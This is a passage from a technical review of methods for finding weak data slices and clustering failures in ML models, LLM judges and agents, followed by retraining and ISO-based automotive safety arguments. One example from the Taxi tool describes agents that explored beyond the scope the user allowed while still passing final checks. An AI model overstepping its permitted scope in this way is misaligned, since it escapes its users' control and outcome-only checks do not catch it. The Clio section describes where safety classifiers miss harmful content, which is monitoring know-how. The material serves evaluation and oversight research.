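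The puzzles had an automatic check for success, so the researchers could test which clusters were linked to failure. Failures to act on feedback occurred in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. Failures to verify progress were more common in successful conversations (89.3% against 70.3%), so a large cluster does not necessarily explain why tasks fail. Adding instructions against all six kinds of error raised the success rate from 60.5% to 70.5%. The study did not compare these instructions with general advice to work carefully, so the gain is weak evidence that the six clusters are the right ones.

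### How the judge's errors affect the clusters

Let r be the true share of conversations that fail, s the share of failures that the judge detects, and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is

s · r + f · (1 − r)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations fail, and the judge detects 80% of the failures but wrongly flags 10% of the good conversations. It flags 40 failures and 95 good conversations. The measured failure rate is then 13.5% instead of 5%, and about 70% of the conversations sent to clustering contain no failure. If the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake, such as treating recent events as invented, these false alarms can form a coherent cluster.

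To estimate s and f, people must label a sample that includes conversations the judge passed, preferably without seeing its verdicts. Checking only the flagged conversations shows how many flags are right but not how many failures the judge missed.

### Clio and the errors of safety classifiers

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to study how people use its model Claude without staff reading their conversations. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and k-means groups the answers into clusters (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside, which helps it choose a name that doesn't also fit neighbouring clusters.

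Claude leaves private details out of both the summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because people coordinating abuse could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. For safety investigations, it drops the conversation and account minimums and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

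Anthropic used Clio to look for errors in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible errors:

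- The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.
- They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. To check them, people rated 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half already flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. That supports using Claude's ratings to compare clusters, but the correlation would be just as high if Claude had rated every conversation one point too low. The sample also probably contained few harmful conversations that the safety tools had missed, which are the cases the method is supposed to find.

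Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

Clusters can also reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's 2024 announcement of *Clio* describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The accounts broke the rules by coordinating, although no individual conversation did.

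Outside researchers have found it harder to check Clio's labels. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used it on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations and found "friction" in 49.7% of them. They counted anything that slowed the user down, including the user's own vague requests, so this is not a failure rate. They had first tested the labelling prompts on ten public conversations for each question. The labels initially matched their own only 56% of the time, and they reworded the prompts until every label matched. Ten correct labels out of ten would be compatible with an accuracy as low as 72% even on new conversations, and these had already been used to revise the prompts. Clio's privacy protections prevented the researchers from checking labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

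### Failures that users do not report

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) suggests that a company relying on user complaints would miss most failures. Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, which they used as the judge, found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user noticed some problems but not others.

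The 79% is high partly because the user wrote only one message in 63% of the sampled conversations and so had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures occurred without any sign from the user.

Potts and Sudhof defined eight types of invisible failure by reading transcripts, with provisional labels from a Claude model, rather than by using a clustering algorithm. The judge could assign several types to one conversation.

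| Type | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without complaining |
| Silent mismatch | The model gives a plausible answer to a different request |
| Confidence trap | The model is confidently wrong, and the user accepts the answer |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The model keeps giving much the same response despite corrections |
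| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | The user or model notices an error but corrects it incompletely |
| Mystery failure | The user does not reach the goal, and no other type explains why |

The first three types in the table were the most common. To test the labels, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations, using Cohen's kappa:

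κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge flagged a random 5% of conversations, they would agree 90.5% of the time, but κ would be 0.

The two models agreed only moderately when they read the transcripts, so the researchers added an earlier stage in which three models tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". The judges then read a short report of these tags.

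| What the judges read | Agreement on failure | κ for failure | κ for type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 86% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Transcript and report | 91% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Report only | 94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The improvement does not show that the labels became more accurate, because both judges read the same report, which had already combined the models' opinions. For the confidence trap, κ rose from 0.51 with transcripts to 0.92 with reports, but κ for the underlying tag "factual error" was only 0.49. The models still often disagreed about whether an answer was wrong, but now at an earlier stage. Potts and Sudhof report no comparison with human labels, so the study gives no estimate of how often the judge was right.

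They also used four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this follows from the design because no user read the new answers. The same three types were the most common, although a model has little chance to drift or get stuck in a loop in a single exchange.

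The judge's errors matter more here because the failure rate is low. Suppose the judge detects every failure but wrongly flags 5% of good answers. About 7% of its flags would be false at a measured failure rate of 41.7%, compared with nearly half at a measured rate of 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was also grading its own answers in this test.

### Clustering the steps of an agent

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, and a summary of the run can omit the step that matters. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) therefore clusters individual steps, such as a message or a tool call with its result. It embeds each step and can group millions of steps with k-means. A language model then names each cluster from a small sample of its steps, which costs far less than having a judge read every run.

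Dar gives five examples from production use. In one, a cluster contained steps where agents explored more widely than the user had allowed, after being told to investigate only a particular input. Each run still completed its task, so a check of the final result would have passed it. In another, a cluster of nearly identical authentication errors led engineers to a revoked credential that was causing failures in many unrelated runs. Someone reading only one of those runs might have treated the error as an isolated problem and worked around it.

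The other three clusters revealed a search tool that wrongly reported no matches, a program missing from the agents' environment, and thousands of repeated lookups of the same unchanging fact. Dar calls the cases anecdotal and does not say how many unhelpful clusters people had to read to find them. The cases show that grouping steps into clusters can expose such problems, but not how reliably.

Once a team understands a problem, it can write a check, such as a search for the authentication error, and run it on every transcript. Taxi first tests the check on runs known to have failed and reports an error if the check misses any. Unlike the original cluster, the check can give a failure rate, and it can detect the problem if it returns.

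### Making the analysis checkable

A finished list of failure types does not show how a judge arrived at it. Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts from the research organisation Transluce, records the work as an "analysis plan", a program whose steps people can inspect. For example, a plan to find out why agents try to open files that don't exist could have four steps:

1. A database query selects 100 transcripts.
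2. A language model reads each transcript separately and describes any such attempt.
3. A second query collects the 100 results.
4. A language model groups them by cause in a single call.

Docent displays the inputs, prompts and outputs of each step, and users can require their approval before a model runs. A reviewer who doubts a cluster can trace it back to the second step and read the transcripts behind it. Reviewers have to do this because, as Transluce warns, each step can cite only the items it received directly. If the last step received only descriptions, it cannot cite the transcripts.

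The plan makes errors easier to find but does not measure how many there are. A reviewer who traces a cluster back to its transcripts sees only those the judge flagged, and must open others to find failures the judge missed. Running the same plan twice does not test the judge's consistency, because Docent reuses the saved results of any unchanged step.

### Stability across runs and judges

Models used as judges usually give the same verdict when they judge the same item again. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models judge the same datasets five times, with settings meant to minimise randomness. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every model and prompt, but this part of the study did not measure whether the verdicts were correct.

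Different language-model judges can also agree with each other more than with people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two language models and human annotators compared pairs of research ideas. The two models gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but each matched the human annotators only about 64% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved ties, and opposite preferences were rare. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for human labels. However, the human annotators agreed exactly with one another only 44% of the time, so one person's labels are not a reliable reference for such subjective questions either.

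The clusters are less stable than a single judge's verdicts. *AgentGrad* (2026), which proposes a way to improve the prompts of agent teams, had a language model group the same written feedback five times. It compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings put the same pairs of items together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. It averaged 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.41 on another, so anyone repeating such an analysis could expect clearly related but different groups.

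The choice of method can change what the clusters are about. Dar grouped 87,140 steps taken by four agents that were checking security warnings in code. Text patterns grouped the steps by behaviour, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Embeddings, applied separately to the steps for each tool, grouped them by the subject of the code. In the subject groups, the agents judged some network warnings correctly only about a quarter of the time, but were right almost 90% of the time about third-party code. Both groupings are reasonable, so a failure type that appears in only one of them could still be real. It needs to be checked on new transcripts, with the same protection against chance findings as any other slice.

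### What clustering misses

A failure may be too rare to form its own cluster, however severe it is. If it occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example. Even if the sample contains one, k-means will usually place it in a larger cluster. If the other 999 conversations in that cluster have a concern rating of 1, a single conversation rated 5 raises the average to only 1.004. A minimum cluster size also hides small groups that the algorithm did separate.

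Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Dropping the minimum cluster size, as Anthropic does in safety investigations, helps with small groups but not with isolated cases. A developer worried about severe failures can instead have the judge rate every conversation for severity and people read the worst ones, regardless of cluster. This still depends on the judge recognising the failure.

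A judge may miss a failure because it shares the tested model's false belief, or because the failure occurs after the transcript ends, when the user runs the code. Potts and Sudhof argue that their judge could reliably detect failures because it was much more capable than the models in WildChat. They acknowledge that developers lack this advantage when monitoring the most capable models.

Clustering an agent's actions can also miss errors of interpretation. In Dar's security test, pairs of models that disagreed about a warning had investigated it almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. For one warning, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but only one model concluded that the code was vulnerable.

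The wording of the prompt also affects which failures appear. Clio groups conversations by their answers to a chosen question, so asking about the user's request produces clusters of topics rather than failure modes. Hernandez and Wilson asked for general descriptions to avoid clusters based on the task, yet 96.7% of the errors in their cluster for misreading images came from one puzzle. That puzzle required agents to read symbols on a grid, so the weakness may be real, but the cluster gives little evidence that agents misread images in other tasks.

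A prompt can make a list of failure types look complete. Potts and Sudhof report that their first seven types covered over 99% of invisible failures, with only ten conversations labelled as mystery failures. But they prompted the judge to use that label sparingly and to choose a specific type if one fitted "even partially". The judge would therefore probably have assigned an unfamiliar kind of failure to one of the existing types.

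## Collecting data and retraining for a discovered slice

After confirming a weak slice, a team can try to fix the model, most obviously by collecting more examples like the ones it gets wrong. Whether this works depends on why the model is weak on that slice.

### Finding the cause first

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that are rare in the training data from those that are inherently hard because they look too much like another class. They define a task's inherent hardness as the lowest error any model could reach on its worst subclass, so retraining can't reduce the worst-subclass error below that level. Wrong labels and misleading shortcuts can also make a slice weak.

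| Cause | Typical sign | Repair that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few examples | Errors fall as training includes more examples of this kind | Collect or generate examples, or give existing ones more weight |
| Wrong labels | Reviewers disagree with many recorded labels | Correct the labels |
| Misleading shortcut | Errors depend on an irrelevant feature, such as a chest drain | Add examples that break the link, or train for the worst group |
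| Missing information | Experts cannot answer from the same image either | Use a better sensor or a second image, or restrict use |

More data of the same kind helps reliably only in the first case. For example, more bone X-rays with the same inconsistent labels for degenerative joint disease would repeat the labelling problem. Doubling a chest X-ray collection would not remove the drain shortcut if the same share of collapsed lungs still had drains. The training data would need X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs and of patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung.

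Before collecting more data, a team can test whether a slice's errors come from having too few examples by training the model once with half of the slice's existing examples and once with all of them. If the error rate on the slice hardly changes, adding more examples of the same kind will probably help little.

Giving examples more weight requires no new data. If 200 of 10,000 pedestrians wear dark clothing and each counts ten times, they make up 17% of the total weight instead of 2%. But the slice still contains only 200 people, and a large network may memorise them.

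### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over f: max over c of (1/n_c) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), summed over the examples i in group c

Here n_c is the number of training examples in group c. Suppose the average loss is 0.60 for the pedestrians in dark clothing and 0.10 for everyone else, for an overall average of 0.110. If a change to the model lowered the first loss to 0.30 and raised the second to 0.11, the overall average would rise to 0.114. Ordinary training minimizes that average, so it would not favor the change. Worst-group training would, because the highest group loss falls by half.

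This objective can fail in large neural networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out that a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss on any group, so the worst group's loss barely differs from the others'. The method worked when they stopped training early or penalised large weights more strongly than usual. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

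Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups in advance. GEORGE instead uses the clusters it finds in the model's embeddings, then trains a new model for the worst cluster. The table compares this model with a standard one, using AUC for skin lesions and accuracy for everything else.

| Dataset | Worst subclass, standard | Worst subclass, GEORGE | Overall, standard | Overall, GEORGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
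| Land and water birds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photos | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

GEORGE adds no data, so the relevant control is to train with different groups. Using the labelled classes as groups worked less well, which suggests that the clusters contributed to the gain. Part of the gain can come from selecting the best checkpoint during training. On the bird photos, selecting the standard model's checkpoint with the highest worst-subclass accuracy raised that accuracy from 63.3% to 68.8%, although this requires subclass labels for the validation data.

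Better clusters raised accuracy on the worst subclass further but also lowered overall accuracy more. With clusters from the pretrained BiT model, accuracy on the worst subclass of the celebrity photos reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that Sohoni and colleagues achieved with human subclass labels. Overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.5%, so the overall error rate roughly doubled.

Retraining did not improve the model's performance on skin lesions that needed a biopsy. Even with the correct subclass labels, the AUC for these lesions stayed at 0.875. Doctors could not diagnose them by eye, so the photos may not contain enough information to classify them more accurately.

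The overall AUC dropped for a different reason. In this dataset, 48% of the harmless lesions appear next to a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise. The published figures imply that the AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.94 for these lesions, but only from 0.922 to 0.912 for harmless lesions without a patch. Most of the overall drop therefore came from losing an advantage that the model would not have had on patients without a patch.

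Bissoto and colleagues marked each training image as inside or outside the X-ray group in which they had noticed many pacemakers, then retrained the model with worst-group training. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The separate pacemaker labels cover only 200 test images, for which balanced accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so the gain could easily be chance. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and report no comparison with a randomly chosen group and no results for other patients after retraining.

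### Targeted and random extra data

A named slice can also serve as a search query. A patent by Bien, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Automatic slice discovery and slice tuning for data mining in autonomous systems*, assigned to GM Cruise, describes a model that finds the attributes and thresholds that define a slice. The model passes them to a "slice miner", which collects matching training data. The patent gives no results.

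Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of such targeting by comparing it with random selection. They set aside a pool of unused images, chose some from the slices where the model did worst, and retrained the model. For comparison, they drew the same number from the pool at random. The table gives scores on a separate test set, averaged over five runs. The scores are accuracy for the bear photos and average precision for the other two tasks.

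| Task | Extra images | Before | Random images | HiBug's slices | HiBug2's slices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Estimating poses | 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

The comparison with random images shows that slice discovery accounts for only part of the 5.9-point gain on bears, because random images alone produced 3.7 points of it. For the detector, random images produced only 0.4 points of the 3.2-point gain, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues attribute detectors' failures mainly to inherently difficult scenes. Some of those scenes may have been hard partly because the training data contained too few of them. The scores cover the whole test set, so they do not show how much the weak slices improved or whether any other slice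 got worse.

Robots record their own failures, and these logs can guide data collection too. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, turn recordings of failures into a taxonomy, a list of named failure types:

1. A program selects frames from before and after each failure, skipping frames that look much like one it has already kept.
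2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the scene and suggests a cause.
3. A language model groups the suggested causes several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list.
4. The language model assigns each failure to the types that fit, or marks it as an outlier.

For a robot that navigated a simulated office by camera, the list included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. The researchers collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with these features, and the failure rate in their sampled runs fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the environment reduced it to 34%, a little under half of the improvement. The researchers do not report separate rates for each failure type or for places where the robot had already done well.

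The suggested causes can also be wrong. For kitchen tasks, a language model compared Gemini's explanations with experts' explanations and judged that 76% matched in simulation and 57% matched on a real robot. Collecting data for a wrong cause could waste much of the effort.

### Generating examples from failures

If suitable examples are rare, a team can generate them. To test this for language models, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 new questions and solutions about the weaknesses that EvalTree had found. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five runs. This gain was 2.5 times the gain from 128 general mathematics questions, which implies that the general questions added about 1.5 points. A programming model improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on data-science problems.

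These scores also cover whole test sets, so the study does not establish that Llama improved on the nine mathematical weaknesses. GPT-4o mini also wrote the solutions, so its mistakes could have entered the training data.

Forge, described in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026), generates examples from failure modes rather than topics. In one case, an agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on a music service. It missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later, an agent made the same mistake and accepted only two of ten payment requests. Forge assigned both errors to a failure mode called "incomplete paginated search".

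Forge then generates four kinds of variation on a failure. One kind needs the same correction in a new setting, and another is a similar case where that correction would be wrong. A third changes the condition that determines the right answer, and the fourth adds distracting information. A second agent checks each example before Forge uses it.

Forge mainly improves a model's prompts and leaves its weights unchanged. On eight benchmarks, the average score was 55.7 with the original prompts and 64.2 after a search for better prompts using the existing examples. Adding examples generated from randomly chosen training tasks lowered the score to 62.4. Guiding the generation with failure modes raised the score to 68.2, and adding the four kinds of variation raised it to 72.2. Yuan and Qian added these components one after another, so the differences do not measure what each would contribute alone.

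Training a model's weights by reinforcement learning on the generated examples gave scores 4 to 8 points higher on three benchmarks than the same number of training steps on the original data. The comparison did not include training on randomly generated examples, so part of the gain may come from more varied data.

### Adjusting or restricting use

Some repairs don't change the model. Sohoni and colleagues note that a single decision threshold for all skin lesions would detect fewer cancers than intended if the difficult cases behave differently from the rest. A clinic could set a separate threshold for those cases, but this would cause more false alarms among them.

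For weak slices in X-ray data, Bissoto and colleagues base the response on the cause. If a feature such as age is medically relevant to the disease, they suggest recalibrating the model for that group. If the imaging method distorts the heart's apparent size, a doctor can order another image. Sending patients in a weak group to a specialist protects them only if the specialist does better than the model on those cases and has time to review them.

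A robot has to recognise the condition while it is moving. Gupta and colleagues gave their list of failure types to a vision-language model that monitored for danger. Its F1 score for predicting crashes in dashcam videos was 71.4% with the list and 54.1% without it. In one office run, the monitor recognised a glass door that the robot had mistaken for an open path and switched the robot to a safer controller. At this accuracy, the monitor would still miss some dangers or stop the robot unnecessarily.

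### When one repair causes another weakness

Repairing one slice can harm another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of misleading patterns that language models rely on, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. For example, a chest X-ray model that no longer relies on drains might rely more on ECG cables, and the resulting errors would appear in a group that nobody had been monitoring.

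GEORGE's lower overall accuracy is direct evidence of a tradeoff, but an average does not show which examples the model now gets wrong. On the bird photos, the 1.6-point drop could be spread over all the birds or concentrated in one species. New errors can also fall outside the slices. A detector trained on many pedestrians in dark clothing may start to report shadows and rubbish bins as people, and a check of pedestrian slices alone would miss these false alarms.

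A list of slices can be out of date after a repair. On a benchmark of everyday app tasks, Forge recorded 21 failure modes before the first round of data generation and 10 before the last, and many of the later ones were different. This does not prove that the repairs caused new failures, since removing common errors makes others more visible and the new examples test different things.

In several of these experiments, the gains on the weak group were much larger than the drop in overall performance, and targeted data often raised the overall score too. The evidence therefore does not support leaving weak slices alone, but the risk of harming other groups is a good reason to measure the effects on them before releasing the new model.

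### Testing the repaired model

A team should test the old and new models on the same fresh examples of the named condition, from places or patients not used in the search or the retraining. The old model's score on the original slice is a poor baseline because the search selected that slice for its low score, which was partly due to chance.

Suppose the old detector misses 160 of 400 new pedestrians in dark clothing and the new one misses 100. If the new detector finds 80 people the old one missed but misses 20 the old one found, the miss rate has fallen by 15 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The team should look at the 20 newly missed people separately, because if they were mostly children, the new detector could have a new problem despite the overall improvement.

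This comparison shows that the new model is better, but not that targeting the slice caused the improvement. To test that, the team needs a third model, retrained with the same number of randomly chosen examples. Results also vary between training runs, so the team should train each version several times.

After retraining, the team should measure every slice on its list again, along with false alarms, and rerun the discovery method on the new model. Some slices will look worse by chance, so the usual corrections for multiple tests apply to drops as well as to weaknesses. A ten-point drop on a small slice may not be statistically significant. For groups where a mistake could injure someone, the team should decide in advance how large a drop it would tolerate and collect enough examples to detect a drop of that size.

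## From weak slices to safety requirements and residual-risk arguments

Retraining rarely removes a weakness completely, so a manufacturer has to decide how much is acceptable and justify that decision. For cars, two ISO documents describe how to do this. They deal with harm caused by the whole vehicle, whereas a weak slice describes one component's errors on one dataset.

### What the two ISO documents require

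In ISO 21448, a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. The standard calls an unconfirmed candidate, such as a newly discovered weak slice, a "potential triggering condition".

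*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rest of the process. The manufacturer identifies hazards, sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and changes the system if necessary. It then tests the system in known hazardous scenarios. It must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios meets the criterion, and it continues to monitor the system after release.

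ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), extends this approach to AI components. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level and concentrates on the assurance argument, a structured case that the component is safe enough. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because applications differ too much. However, it describes a dataset life cycle in which engineers look for gaps that could affect safety, write requirements for the data and check that the data meet them.

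According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over.

ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. A successor series, ISO 8800, is at an early stage, and ISO registered its first part, on definitions, in October 2026.

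### From a slice to a measurable requirement

Suppose a car drives itself in towns at up to 50 km/h. Its camera-based detector is weak on partly hidden pedestrians at night, and new data confirm the weakness.

The team first has to define the condition precisely enough that two people would collect the same kind of data. "Night" could mean less than 10 lux of light, and "partly hidden" could mean that an object covers 30% to 70% of the body. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines conditions for automated valet parking this way, with light in lux and fog as visibility in metres.

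Next, the team checks whether the condition lies within the ODD, which it does here because the car drives in towns at night. If the ODD covered only motorways without pedestrians, the team would still have to consider the slice, because a driver might switch the system on in a town. ISO 21448 treats such foreseeable misuse as a potential triggering condition. The requirement might then be to prevent the system from being activated in towns.

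The third step links the detector's error to a hazard. If the detector misses the pedestrian and no other sensor detects them, the car does not brake and may hit them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a fault tree to trace a similar hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, back to measurable conditions. Engineers also rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the accident.

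A slice can make the resulting safety goal more specific. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) start from a network's general failure to handle unfamiliar conditions. Their goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios", which no finite test can confirm. With a slice, a team can instead set a limit on how often the network misses pedestrians who meet the definition above, and test whether it stays within that limit.

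To set that limit, suppose the acceptance criterion allows the car to fail to brake for such a pedestrian once in 10 million km. If the car meets one in its path every 10,000 km, it will have 1,000 such encounters in that distance and may fail in 0.1% of them. If radar detects 90% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the camera may miss 1%. If radar detects only half of them, the limit for the camera is 0.2%. The team must measure the radar's detection rate on pedestrians that the camera missed, because a parked car can hide a person from both sensors.

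The requirement also has to define a miss. Many tests count a detection as correct if its IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, is at least 0.5. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that this threshold can mislead. A box with an IoU above 0.5 can leave one side of a pedestrian uncovered, and the car may plan a path through that side. A box that is far too large can have an IoU below 0.5, even though a car that stays outside it will not hit the pedestrian. Cheng et al. therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. For a partly hidden person, the requirement must also state whether the box has to cover the hidden part of the body.

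### Data and tests for the slice

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that vehicle safety requirements lead to requirements for the AI component, which lead to requirements for its data. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues propose linking each safety requirement to measurable properties of the dataset and to evidence that the dataset has them. For the hidden pedestrian, the team could require 300 separate encounters from several cities and seasons, none of them used in training or in the search for weak slices.

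The data requirement should also cover label quality. Cheng and colleagues used a theorem prover to check an argument that enlarged boxes would always cover pedestrians. They assumed that the boxes covered every label in the training data and that the detector would behave the same way throughout the ODD. The proof failed until they added the claim that the labels enclose the pedestrians.

The number of encounters follows from the permitted miss rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

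p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 encounters without a miss therefore supports a limit of 1%. A limit of 0.2% requires 1,500 encounters, and 0.1% requires 3,000. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to allow for one miss under the 1% limit should plan for about 470 encounters from the start.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to assessing AI with methods designed for random hardware failures, because software fails systematically. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will normally miss them every time it processes that image. The 3/n bound can still be valid, but only if the n samples are separate encounters chosen at random, not frames of the same one. The bound also doesn't explain why the detector fails.

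### Repair, add a sensor, restrict use or accept

If the detector fails the test, the team has several options:

| Decision | Example | What the team must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | Retrain with more hidden pedestrians at night | The new model meets the limit on new encounters and causes no unacceptable harm elsewhere |
| Add a sensor | Install an infrared camera | It detects enough of the people whom the other sensors miss |
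| Restrict use | Slow to 30 km/h at night beside parked cars | The car recognises these conditions, and the lower speed is sufficient |
| Accept | Leave the system unchanged | The remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion |

A restriction must depend on something the car can detect. "Slow down for partly hidden pedestrians" would not work, because the detector often misses them. Darkness and parked cars are easier to detect. The braking distance at 30 km/h is 36% of that at 50 km/h.

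Restrictions can be too broad. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate. A single limit for all driving was unnecessarily strict in four of six scenarios, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a limit on severe errors, because two conditions with the same average error can differ in how often the error is dangerous.

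Manufacturers also need to state why they accept a risk. Betschinske and colleagues list the rationales that ISO 21448 offers, such as that the risk has been reduced as far as reasonably possible or that the system prevents more harm than it causes. Rarity alone does not justify accepting a slice's risk, because a rare slice can still account for much of the total risk.

### Adding up the slices

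If the slices do not overlap and together cover all encounters, the overall failure rate is the sum of each slice's exposure multiplied by its failure rate. Exposure is the share of encounters that fall into the slice. Using upper bounds for the failure rates gives an upper bound for the total:

| Slice | Exposure | Trials without failure | Upper bound | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
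| Daytime | 0.90 | 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Night, pedestrian fully visible | 0.08 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Night, pedestrian partly hidden | 0.02 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | 3,330 | – | 0.0037 |

The rarest slice accounts for 54% of the total because 30 trials without an error are only weak evidence of a low error rate. The detector made no errors in any slice, so the figure does not show that it performs worst on hidden pedestrians.

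Further tests would help most with hidden pedestrians. Another 270 failure-free trials there would lower the total in the table from 0.0037 to 0.0019, while the same number of daytime trials would lower it only to about 0.0036. For a fixed number of failure-free trials, the total is smallest when the trials are in proportion to the square roots of the exposures. With 3,330 trials, the best split is about 2,300, 690 and 340, which gives a total of 0.0017.

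If the team had instead drawn all 3,330 encounters at random from real driving, zero failures would bound the overall rate at 0.0009. This is lower than the sum of the slices, but it applies only to the same mix of conditions. If the exposures change to 0.82, 0.08 and 0.10 in winter, the team can recalculate the total from the original table and get 0.0116, about three times the earlier figure. The team could not update the single overall bound this way.

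The calculation needs refining before it can support a safety argument. Discovered slices often overlap, so the team must divide them into separate groups to avoid counting an encounter twice. Each of the three bounds has 95% confidence, but the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Using 4.1/n instead of 3/n guarantees 95% for all three together and raises the total to 0.0051. The team must also weight failures by their likely consequences, because ISO 21448 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

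### Conditions nobody has named

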